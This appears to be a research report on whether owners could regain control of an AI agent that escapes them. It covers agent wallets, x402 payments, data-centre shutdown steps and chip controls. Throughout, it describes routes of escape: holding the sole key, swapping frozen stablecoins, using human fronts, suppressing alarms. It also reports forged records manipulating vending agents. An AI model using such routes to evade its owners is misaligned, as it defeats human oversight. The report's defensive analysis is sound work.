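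The reserve improves the deployer's worst-case outcome in a dispute with its vendor, but it helps much less against an agent that keeps the business's records and passwords where a replacement can't reach them.

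## Payment records: cryptocurrency wallets and agent payment systems

Money is one of the easiest assets for an agent to move out of its owner's reach. Whether the owner can stop a transfer depends on who has to approve it. A bank always has to approve transfers from a bank account, but a transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet may need only the agent's approval.

### Banks as a point of control

American banks have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. For a company, the standard rule also requires them to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of it and one person with significant responsibility for running it. An AI agent can't fill either role because both require a human. Even if courts accepted Bayern's company without members, it would have trouble opening an account, because it has no owner to name and the bank would still require a human manager. But the check confirms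 only that a person exists, not that this person makes the decisions. An agent can pass it by using a willing person as a front, as ClawBank's Manfred may have done.

The identity check helps an owner most when something has gone wrong. If an agent has changed every password at a company, the directors can still go to the bank, prove who they are and ask it to lock the agent out, because the bank owes the money to its customer, not to whoever knows the password. The bank can also freeze the account under a court order or because it suspects fraud.

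Banks can also undo some payments. A cardholder who disputes a purchase may get a chargeback, in which the bank takes the money back from the merchant. Wire transfers are much harder to recover. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* points out that the deadlines and evidence rules for chargebacks suit people, who place one clear order at a time. Nobody has settled how to reverse a payment that went wrong when an agent buys thousands of times an hour, or pays other agents that pay others.

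Cards are also too expensive for very small purchases. Harvey, in *Who Pays the Agent?*, puts the fixed fee at roughly 30 cents, so a three-cent weather forecast would cost an agent 33 cents. This is the main commercial reason for paying in stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Harvey estimates that a stablecoin transfer costs a hundredth of a cent. Figures for August 2026 in Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) imply a cost closer to a tenth of a cent, still far cheaper than a card.

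### Who can stop a payment from a wallet

A cryptocurrency wallet has an address, which anyone can pay into, and a private key, a long secret number. The computers that maintain the blockchain will move money out of the address for whoever signs an instruction with that key. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list two features of cryptocurrency that bear directly on AI: anyone can open an account and transfer funds without registering, and transfers are irreversible.

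Unlike a bank password, the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can't be reset for an owner who proves their identity. Any copy of the key works, so if an owner and an agent both have one, whoever moves the money first gets it. Suppose an agent keeps $300,000 in a wallet and stores the only copy of the key on a rented server. Deleting the server would stop the agent from spending the money, but nobody could then recover it. The owner should stop the server, copy its storage and look for the key before deleting anything.

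Custody means holding the key. The four usual arrangements give very different people the power to refuse a payment.

| Arrangement | Who signs | Who can stop a payment | What an owner has to worry about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodial account | A company that holds the key | That company, and the customer through it | The company may fail, or refuse a legitimate payment |
| Key split among parties | Enough of the parties together | Any group whose parts the others cannot do without | The agent may obtain several parts |
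| Smart-contract wallet with spending limits | The agent, within the limits | A program on the blockchain; whoever can change its rules | Errors in the program, or an agent that can raise its own limit |
| Self-custody by the agent | The agent alone | Nobody before it signs; afterwards, perhaps the token's issuer or the seller | The owner may never recover the money |

Whether splitting a key protects its owner depends on which combinations of parts can sign. Suppose a company, its agent and a security firm each hold one part, and any two can sign. The agent can't pay alone, and the company and the firm can move the money without it. But the company has no veto, because the agent and the firm could sign together. If the rule required all three parts, everyone would have a veto, but losing one part would lock up the money permanently. An owner should want every valid combination to include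 someone who would refuse a bad payment, and at least one combination to exclude the agent.

A smart-contract wallet is a program on the blockchain that holds money and enforces rules for spending it. If the wallet limits spending to $100 a day, an agent that steals unnoticed for 30 days can take at most $3,000. The limit works even when nobody notices a problem, which is true of few other controls. But like a cap on a bank balance, it does not limit debts.

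MetaMask, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, offers a wallet for agents. Its keys stay in a sealed part of a server's processor, and the agent can't reach the user's main wallet. MetaMask tells users that they "retain self-custody". Here the term means that the user has custody, which is nearly the opposite of an agent holding its own key.

### One x402 payment from request to settlement

x402 is the most widely used protocol, or shared set of technical rules, for payments by software. It launched in May 2025, after the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare had developed it. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 14 July that a new body with 40 members would maintain it. The name comes from a web status code, 402, which engineers set aside in 1997 for "Payment Required" and which then had almost no use for decades.

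Coinbase's *How x402 works* describes the sequence. Suppose an agent is trying to buy the three-cent forecast and has a wallet containing USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the American company Circle.

1. The agent's software requests the forecast from the seller's server.
2. The server returns code 402, with the price, the address to pay and the tokens the seller accepts.
3. The agent, or a wallet service working for it, signs an authorization to move three cents to that address, and repeats the request with the authorization attached.
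4. The server passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain for sellers, which checks that it is valid.
5. The server prepares the forecast.
6. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain, and the three cents move. The facilitator normally pays the network fee.
7. The server delivers the forecast and confirms the payment.

The principal's side can refuse a payment only at the third step, and only if someone other than the agent controls the signing. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) observes that no person reviews the payment between signature and broadcast, so there is no point at which to hold it or show a confirmation screen. The facilitator can refuse to submit a payment, but Cloudflare describes facilitators as optional and notes that they never hold the money. If one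 refused, the seller could use another or submit the authorization itself.

After paying, a buyer depends on the seller for a refund unless they used escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money temporarily. Bitquery found one such program for merchants on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. In August it handled 168,506 authorizations, of which merchants or buyers cancelled 109 before collection, and it made 70 refunds. Bitquery infers that buyers are satisfied, which may be true of people, but the figures would also fit buyers that never check what they bought.

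### How much authority stays with the user

Payment systems for agents differ in what the user decides and when. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets the user decide the most. She cryptographically signs instructions called mandates. If she is present, she can approve a specific basket at a specific price. If not, she signs conditions in advance, such as a product and a maximum price, and the agent buys within them.

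Mastercard's Verifiable Intent similarly links a cardholder's identity and instructions to the agent's purchase in a signed record, which a merchant or bank can compare with what the agent bought. The cardholder does not necessarily approve each purchase, but if the agent exceeds its instructions, she has good evidence of it and can dispute the charge through the card system.

AP2 and Verifiable Intent cover how an agent proves its authority and leave custody of the money to others. They protect the user only if a merchant, bank or wallet provider checks the record and rejects payments that don't match it. An agent with its own wallet could bypass both by buying from a seller that doesn't ask for a mandate.

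Amazon's AgentCore Payments has the user decide earlier. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) announced it as a preview on 7 May, and Amazon has since released it generally. The user puts money into a wallet through a website that the agent can't reach and then separately gives the agent permission to spend, according to HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*. The developer sets a budget and an expiry time for each session. When the agent receives a 402 response, Amazon's service checks the session's limit, fetches the signing key and signs, according to *AgentCore payments* by Privy, the wallet company that Stripe owns.

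The user decides how much the agent could lose in total, the developer decides how much it can spend per session, and neither approves individual purchases. The session budget limits total spending only if someone also controls when new sessions open. If the agent's software could open them by itself, a $10 budget would allow $500 of spending across 50 sessions, and only the wallet's balance would limit the total.

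Coinbase's Agentic Wallets give an agent its own wallet, which the user may have no part in running day to day. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* describes caps per session and per transaction, keys that the model never sees, and automatic blocking of high-risk transactions. According to Eco's *Coinbase agentic wallets*, Coinbase also splits each key and holds it in a protected area of Amazon's servers. This gives the owner less protection than splitting the key among independent parties would, because Coinbase runs the system that checks the limits and produces the signature. For most purposes the wallet resembles a custodial account, which suits an owner who wants someone able to stop the agent, provided Coinbase responds quickly.

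Coinbase says agents can log in to these wallets with a code sent by email. An agent that runs its company's inbox, as Mona does at the café in Stockholm, could therefore receive the code without human help. If the owner administers the wallet through the same inbox, the agent may also be able to change the wallet's settings. A separate address for the owner costs nothing and would prevent this.

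Caps on single payments do little to limit spending by software that can pay several times a second. Bitquery tracked a wallet on Base that paid one address 13.2 million times in 52 days, at about 0.7 cents each, or around $1,800 a day. A cap of $1 per payment would have had almost no effect. A daily or monthly cap works much better for such an agent.

### How much money agents move

In August 2026 the protocol's website, x402.org, showed about 75 million transactions worth $24 million over the previous 30 days, an average of 32 cents each. These figures are almost certainly old, because the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) quoted the same ones in July and Nevermined's *Agentic Payments & Settlement* gives them as the total by December 2025.

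Other totals confirm this. KPMG's *The next era of payments* put the cumulative number of x402 transactions at 161.3 million in February 2026, and Merit Systems' *What is x402* (2026) put it at 191.5 million on 11 July. If both used the same method, x402 handled about 30 million transactions in roughly five months, well under half of what x402.org displayed for one month. The displayed figures would fit late 2025 better. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of these records, counted 64.3 million payments on Base alone in November 2025.

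| Source | Period | What it counts | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402.org | "Last 30 days", as displayed in August 2026 | All x402 transactions | 75 million | $24 million |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base, through listed facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | All x402 less identified test and self-dealing activity | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
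| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana and Polygon, through known facilitators | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | Five blockchains, every payment signed in the form x402 uses | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion |

Bitquery's $2.6 billion is so much larger because it includes transfers by other businesses. x402 uses a signing method from an older standard, and those businesses use it too. A single program that moves USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of the money. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) confirms that a settled x402 payment looks the same as any other USDC transfer authorized this way. Ling and colleagues therefore counted only transfers that came through facilitators on published lists. Without that filter, they would have counted $772 million on Base instead of $44 million.

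Averages are also misleading because a small number of larger payments carries nearly all of the money. Harvey puts the median payment between one and ten cents. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis in which payments above $1 make up 95% of the value on Base.

#### Payments that never leave home

Most of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted went between linked wallets. They traced where each wallet's money came from and where the recipient sent it next, then sorted the payments by what they could prove from the ledger. They classed 21% as fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. Another 64% stayed within a group of wallets that shared a source of funds or had improbably similar addresses. Only 15% reached anyone outside such a group.

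In November 2025, three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves, then stopped within two seconds of one another. In another case, 337 wallets linked to a service called lnpay made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received $415,765 and sent $408,848 back to the wallet that had funded the group, so the payments cost the funder less than $7,000.

Anyone can inflate the count this way because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments cost the facilitators about $356,000. Public rankings sort services by number of transactions, which gives operators a reason to generate more. The count fell the most, in a sustained way, when the largest facilitator began charging per payment on 1 January 2026, although some of the big groups of wallets were winding down at about the same time.

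Not all internal payments are deceptive. A company that runs wallets for thousands of customers' agents may fund them from one account, and transfers among them could be its bookkeeping. Ling and colleagues therefore make no claim about intent and give only a range for independent activity. The lower bound is $187,861, which demonstrably went from outside any linked group to services in Coinbase's public catalogue. The upper bound is $20.3 million, which includes every payment that was not provably fictitious. This hundredfold range is too wide to show much about the true size, but its upper bound is still less than half of the headline value.

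Estimates of the artificial share also vary with the date. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, reports that the data company Artemis classed 64% of transactions between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026 as artificial. In a separate article, Four Pillars cites Artemis as finding that the share fell from around 90% early on to somewhere above 20%. Outsiders can't check Artemis's method because the company keeps it secret to stop operators from evading it.

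#### Which payers are AI agents?

Removing self-dealing leaves real commerce, but some of it may not come from AI agents, because a simple script can make the same payments. Hodge first removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million of the $52.7 million. He then used two tests to pick out payers that might be agents. The looser test accepted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller.

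By these tests, between 0.6% and 7.5% of the money came from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. The estimate could be too low, because an agent that always pays one service the same price looks like a script, and Hodge acknowledges that many agents may pay this way. In 2026 the agents he identified have moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month combined, roughly what Andon Labs pays in rent for its San Francisco shop.

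Bitquery reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. Two repeating relationships made up 83% of what it classed as agent payments in August. One involved the Base wallet that pays every third of a second. The other was a cycle of 5.7 million payments on the Polygon blockchain of one cent each, about $57,000 in total. The remaining 2.2 million or so payments a month were spread across thousands of buyers and sellers.

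People may be behind much of the genuine demand. Ling and colleagues found that wallets paying for advertised services were much more active at some hours than at others, while the fictitious payers were about equally active around the clock. This would happen if people gave the software its tasks during their waking hours.

For an owner worried about losing control, the larger gap in this evidence is that a ledger does not show who holds a wallet's key. If a wallet pays for a thousand forecasts a day, the agent may fully control the money, or Coinbase may hold the key and be able to stop the payments immediately. Products such as Amazon's and Coinbase's make the second arrangement easy, so even a large volume of agent payments would not show that many agents had escaped their owners' control.

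### What can still stop an agent that holds its own key

Suppose an agent has moved $10,000 of its owner's USDC to a wallet whose key only the agent has. The owner cannot cancel the transfer. Several other parties can still interfere with the money, though each can fail.

Circle, which issues USDC, can block an address and so freeze the USDC there. In August 2022 it blocked addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a service for disguising the source of cryptocurrency, after the US Treasury sanctioned the service. Harvey reports that 98.6% of 176 million x402 payments settled in USDC. *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) gives 98.8% for September, and Hodge finds 99.6% by value. Circle could therefore freeze almost all of the money agents now spend.

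These percentages overstate how much a freeze would protect an owner, because they describe agents with no reason to avoid USDC. An agent that expected a freeze could use an automated exchange to swap its $10,000 for ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, within a minute or so. Ether, like bitcoin, has no issuer who can block an address. The owner has to notice the theft, trace the address and persuade Circle or a court to act, which could easily take days. A freeze also only stops the money from moving. Getting it back takes further steps, and the owner has no right to order the freeze or the return.

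Issuers can freeze some other stablecoins too. Tether, for example, can freeze USDT, which Coinbase's business customers can now also accept (Bacudo, 2026, *Coinbase adds AI agent & USDT payments for merchants*). But x402 also lets sellers accept any token that follows the common standards on Ethereum-type blockchains or Solana, according to Coinbase's documentation. Many of those tokens cannot be frozen by anyone.

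**Exchanges.** An agent that needs dollars, perhaps to pay rent, has to find someone to convert its cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues explain that American guidance from 2013 treats businesses that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. Exchanges must therefore check their customers' identity, while someone who only holds and spends tokens need not register. An exchange could refuse the agent or hold the money for the owner, but a person acting for the agent could still pass the identity check.

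This control fails when the seller takes cryptocurrency directly, because the agent never needs an exchange. It may still apply later if the seller converts the tokens to dollars, since the seller's exchange can see on the public ledger where the money came from and may ask about it. Sellers who know this have a reason to avoid stolen funds, though a weaker one if they plan to spend the tokens without converting them. They can avoid stolen funds only if they or their facilitator check for them.

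**Sellers.** Any seller can refuse payment from a particular wallet address or require customers to prove who they are. Circle and Proof, an identity company, planned to demonstrate a checkout in October that would give the merchant evidence of the buyer's identity and approval before an agent paid, according to EconoTimes' *Circle and Proof Plan USDC Checkout With Buyer Approval for AI Agents* (2026). But x402 appeals to sellers because it lets them skip these checks; Cloudflare says clients "need only a crypto wallet".

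The agent needs only one willing seller for each thing it buys, so refusal by most sellers would not stop it. For now, it has few sellers to choose from. AWS advertises access to more than 10,000 x402 services through Coinbase's catalogue, but when Ling and colleagues examined the catalogue in June 2026, its 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 payment addresses. Only 249 of those addresses had ever earned at least $10. Of the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 still responded with a request for payment. The agent could buy data from such sellers, but it would also need someone to rent it a server.

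**Network operators.** TFTC, a site that promotes Bitcoin, argues that every x402 payment on Base depends on two companies, Circle for the token and Coinbase for the network. Bitquery found that 20 wallets with a common source of funds, apparently working for a single facilitator, relayed nine in ten x402 payments on Base in August. If that facilitator refused to serve an address, most sellers on Base would stop receiving payments from that address until they changed facilitator. None of this would help against an agent that moved to another blockchain.

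The problem is harder to notice than it would be with a bank account. Hodge points out that agents' payments are too small to trigger most alerts based on value and so numerous that they exceed most thresholds based on count. A compliance team would either miss them or receive an alert for every agent. The public ledger lets the owner trace stolen money from address to address without asking any bank for records, but tracing the money does not recover it.

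An owner is better off never giving the agent the key. A custodian that can refuse payments restores much of the control a bank provides, but also gains power over the owner's business. Harvey counts Coinbase in five of the six layers of the new payment system, including the wallet, the protocol and the network. A business whose agent relies on Coinbase for all five could lose its means of payment through one mistaken block by Coinbase, so it should keep enough money in an ordinary bank account to pay its suppliers while it disputes it.

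## Infrastructure surveys: who runs and guards data centres, power and machines

An agent that holds its own cryptocurrency key still has to run on somebody's machines. Satellite images, building permits and company accounts show fairly well where the biggest machines are and who owns them, but they give much less information about who could switch them off in a dispute.

### What a large model needs

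Large models run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 of them in a cabinet about two metres tall. The rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes and about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air can't carry away that much heat, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips, and large units outside the building release it. The site also needs network links, backup power, spare parts and people to fit them.

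Without cooling, servers overheat and slow down or switch themselves off, usually within minutes. Withholding spare parts would take far longer to stop a model, because AI hardware generally lasts several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) reports that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. The total is now much higher. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

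Epoch AI listed these as the largest sites in late November 2026:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

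The 99 sites in the survey can draw 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so either site could be the larger.

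### How concentration helps owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. About 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. This concentration makes it easier to stop a model, because there are few owners to contact and their largest sites can't be moved or hidden from satellites, which can pick out the cooling equipment. An agent that needed hundreds of megawatts would have almost no other sites to run on.

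The companies that own the chips have the leverage, and the principal is rarely one of them. Even the leading AI vendors mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that they owned very little of this hardware. Colossus 1, which set the record for computing capacity in 2024, belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. A café that rents a model from a vendor that rents its chips is two steps removed from the company that owns them.

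Concentrated ownership is also weaker protection against an agent that needs only a few servers. Suppose one copy of a capable model needs the equivalent of 16 H100s. Owners outside the five largest held 29% of capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 5.9 million H100s, which is enough for some 366,000 copies. An agent looking for a new host would need only one of them to rent to it or have poor security.

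### From a software command to a power cut

An operator that wants to stop a running model can start with measures that affect little else, and move on if they fail.

| Step | Who must cooperate | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revoke the agent's keys and end its program | The deployer | The agent's useful work |
| 2. Stop the model and its automatic restarts | The vendor or cloud host | Other customers' agents, if they share those copies of the model |
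| 3. Disconnect the machines from the network | The cloud host, perhaps a telecoms company | Any other online service on those machines |
| 4. Switch off the servers or racks | The host or staff at the site | Other jobs on the same hardware |
| 5. Cut the building's main and backup power | The site's operator, the utility and any power station on site | All computing in the building |
| 6. Shut down several sites, networks or part of the grid | Governments and many companies | Potentially payments, hospitals and water supplies |

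The second step has two parts because scheduling software normally treats a stopped program as crashed and restarts it. If an operator ends the program but leaves the scheduler's instructions in place, the program may restart within seconds.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cutting power to a data centre means disconnecting both the main and backup supplies, and recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of the same buildings. Those supplies can include a lot of on-site generation. Plans for one data centre in Amazon's programme for Anthropic include 238 emergency diesel generators, and Stargate Abilene was designed to start on gas power generated at the site. Clean-air permits limit how long diesel generators may run, but they don't physically stop a running generator.

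Texas has given part of this power to an outsider, the state's grid operator, ERCOT. A law signed in June 2025 lets ERCOT disconnect data centres remotely when the grid is under extreme stress, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the law defines large customers as those needing 75 megawatts or more, and requires a "kill switch" for those that connect beside existing power plants. White & Case, another law firm, describes a regulators' order requiring a data centre beside the Goodnight wind farm to disconnect completely from the grid when ERCOT instructs it to in a transmission emergency.

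The switch can do less than its nickname suggests. It disconnects a site from the grid, but a site with its own generators could keep its models running. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, not to stop dangerous agents, and suddenly disconnecting a site can even cause the grid problems it is meant to prevent. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports ERCOT's concern that losing large computing loads could make the grid's voltage and frequency unstable. Stargate Abilene can draw about as much power as San Diego uses on average, so anyone planning to cut it off should involve the grid operator beforehand.

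Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts the steps by the damage they do. The mildest class affects at most one data centre. The next shuts down groups of data centres, parts of the network or fleets of robots. The most severe shuts down power and production, and could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher expects few cases in between, because an AI system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many.

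For accidents, such as agents reacting to each other faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. That is the right default for safety, but every fault in the breaker would cause an outage, which gives the owner a reason to bypass it. Against a system that is actively resisting, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate steps that stay in force until someone confirms the threat is gone, because a dormant copy could otherwise restart when the network came back.

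How far an owner has to go down the table depends mostly on where the agent is running. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres, but they don't know whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the condition that stopping the system must not create a greater hazard, which applies even inside a data centre. For example, an owner who could reach every server might still hesitate to shut down an agent that runs a hospital's pharmacy.

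### What already runs itself

These steps require someone at the site who can carry them out without the agent's help. Epoch AI's surveys record power, chips, cost and ownership but not staffing, so most evidence about automation comes from companies' own accounts and from outages.

**Scheduling.** Software has assigned programs to machines for years. Google described in 2015 how its system, Borg, placed and restarted programs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Engineers can still take machines out of service, and routine repairs give them frequent practice, but they normally do it through the same software. In October 2025, two parts of an automated system at Amazon's cloud business interfered with each other and erased the network address of a major database service in Virginia. The system couldn't repair the damage, and engineers took more than two hours to correct it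 by hand, even though nothing was opposing them.

**Cooling and power.** In 2018 Google let an AI system directly control the cooling in several data centres, after two years of using it only to advise staff. A local control system checked each instruction against limits set by the operators, and staff could take back control at any time. Backup power also starts automatically, because people would be too slow. Operators regularly test that their generators will keep a site running, but few customers would welcome a test of whether the site can be shut down and kept off.

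**Access control.** Electronic locks can keep an owner out even when no AI is involved. In October 2021 a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet and from each other, and disabled many of the tools engineers needed to fix the fault. The company sent engineers to the sites, but physical security slowed them down, and Facebook was offline for about six hours. It had a way to make repairs on site, but had not prepared it well enough for a failure of this size. If an agent managed the locks, an owner would want a mechanical key and a guard who knew the owner by sight.

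**Security monitoring.** Software can sort camera footage and alarms so that guards have less to watch. Guards can still walk around the building, but they may have no reason to if the screen shows nothing unusual. An agent that could suppress an alarm, or weaken the program that monitors the agent, would gain time without having to lock anyone out. Operators publish little about how often guards check what the software shows against what is happening on site.

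Novva, a data centre company in Utah, has used four-legged robots from Boston Dynamics to patrol and take temperature readings. Such inspection is much easier than replacing a failed processor connected to coolant pipes. Gruetzemacher includes robots and factories, along with data centres, networks and power, in the infrastructure an AI system would need to survive on a global scale. While people do the repairs, they can refuse to continue, but the hardware lasts for years, so a refusal would degrade the system too slowly to help in an emergency.

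Governments have rehearsed their part mainly through discussion. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to know who was responsible before they could decide on an international response. The exercise is evidence of how slowly governments might make such a decision, but it did not test whether anyone could turn off a data centre.

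### Shops, keys and hired hands

Agents that run shops depend more visibly on people. Anthropic and Andon Labs ran their first trial in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025, using a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. People did the physical work there, as they have since at Andon Labs' vending machines, the café in Stockholm and Andon Market. The agent did not physically guard the premises in any of these trials, and anyone from Andon Labs could walk in and unplug the till.

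The easiest way to take over such a shop may be to persuade the agent. In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* let Andon Labs' and Anthropic's agents run a vending machine in its newsroom. Reporters gave the agents forged records of a board meeting that suspended the authority of the agent in charge, and the agents made everything free. The machine's owner lost control of prices to the customers but could still have locked the machine.

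Hired workers can guard the premises for either the owner or the AI agent. Andon Labs employs the café's baristas, so it can tell them to ignore the agent, Mona, but they would need to recognize the instruction as genuine. Mona has used employees' names in emails before, so a barista who received conflicting emails under the same manager's name would have trouble knowing which to believe. Staff who have met the owner and can call them on a number the agent can't change are better protection than the employment contract alone.

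An agent that left its owner could try to hire people through online marketplaces such as Upwork. Barnett and colleagues suggest that these platforms could require customers to prove that they are human or identify themselves, and that governments could run publicity campaigns asking people not to work for rogue AI systems. Identity checks would make hiring harder, but a person fronting for the agent could pass them. A campaign would not deter workers who believed their client was human.

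### Controls built into the chips

Switching off a server normally requires access to the machine, its software or its power supply. A control built into the chip could let somebody act remotely, even if everyone on site refused to help. Proposed controls range from checking a chip's location to disabling it.

A location check can rely on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip's distance in kilometres satisfies

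d ≤ 100,000t

because the signal has to go both ways. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther off. To make it seem nearer, a smuggler would have to extract the key and leave it behind in another device.

The US Congress is considering a requirement of this kind in the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, declarations by companies and signals from the chip. The act is one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers may add to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*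 (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time signalled support for stronger restrictions on chip sales to China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately it could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm this. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated hardware location tracking as low in readiness, which by their definition means it lacked even working prototypes. Foster and the sceptics could both be partly right, because making a chip respond to a signal is easier than stopping a determined owner from faking the response.

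In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the version a House committee passed in March is too weak. It allows "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips, and gives the government up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point about audits is sound, because an inspection that the owner can predict is a poor test of what the owner does the rest of the time.

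The act would change little for the owner of an AI agent. Its requirement covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, while most AI computing is in the United States. Verifying a chip's location would not show who was giving it instructions, and the text Rehman quotes does not require a way to switch the chip off.

An operating licence would let a chip run only while it had a valid permission signed with somebody's secret key. A 30-day licence could leave a dangerous agent running for a month. A one-hour licence would greatly reduce that risk, but a fault at the issuing office would stop every chip that depended on it within an hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that manufacturers would probably have to build in protection against tampering, and that a mechanism able to resist adversaries may be difficult to design. Most chips already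 in use would lack such protection.

Who holds the key matters more than how the licence works. A cloud company that held the key to its own chips could stop its machines even after an agent had taken over the administrator accounts. If the chipmaker or a government held it, the chips' owner would depend on yet another party, and foreign buyers might reasonably fear losing the use of their computers in a diplomatic dispute. Nvidia argued in 2025 that built-in kill switches would be a gift to hackers. This objection applies whoever holds the key, because a thief who stole it could disable many sites at once. Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre controls as much closer to ready than controls inside the chip, and an owner that can cut power to its own racks already has most of the control a licence would give it.

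### When the owner and the operator disagree

Infrastructure surveys are much better at locating buildings than at identifying who controls them. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its survey covered 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The rest includes smaller sites, which are harder to find and might suit a runaway agent better.

Even for a site in the survey, "owner" is an approximate term. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the group assigns ownership informally, without strict legal or financial criteria. Developers or outside investors may own part of a site through a joint venture, and a company that owns a whole site may have pledged it to lenders. If the company defaulted, the lenders could gain a say in what happened to the machines, and would probably want them to keep earning money.

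At Stargate Abilene, Oracle is the listed owner, OpenAI is the user, and Crusoe is developing the campus. If the owner of a site like this ordered a shutdown and the building's operator refused, the owner could stop the software remotely if its administrator accounts still worked, or ask the utility to cut the power. The operator could start its generators and keep the owner's engineers outside. A court would probably settle the dispute according to their contracts, but that might take weeks. Until then, whoever controlled the accounts, breakers and doors would decide whether the machines ran.

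An agent that handled the operator's messages and work orders could affect the outcome without controlling any of those directly, because staff might keep the site running in the belief that the owner wanted them to. Public surveys don't record who at each site can cut both main and backup power without going through such an agent, how long it would take them, or when they last tried.

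## Experiments: can agents earn their keep and find their own compute?

An agent that left its owner would have to rent a server, which takes money, or use somebody else's without permission. Researchers have tested parts of both routes, mostly on machines they set up themselves. Qu and colleagues imagined an agent that covers its own costs and then copies itself to a second server. They sort agents into four levels, each less dependent on any single party than the one before.

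| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts, compute and money | The sponsor, by ending the program or revoking its credentials |
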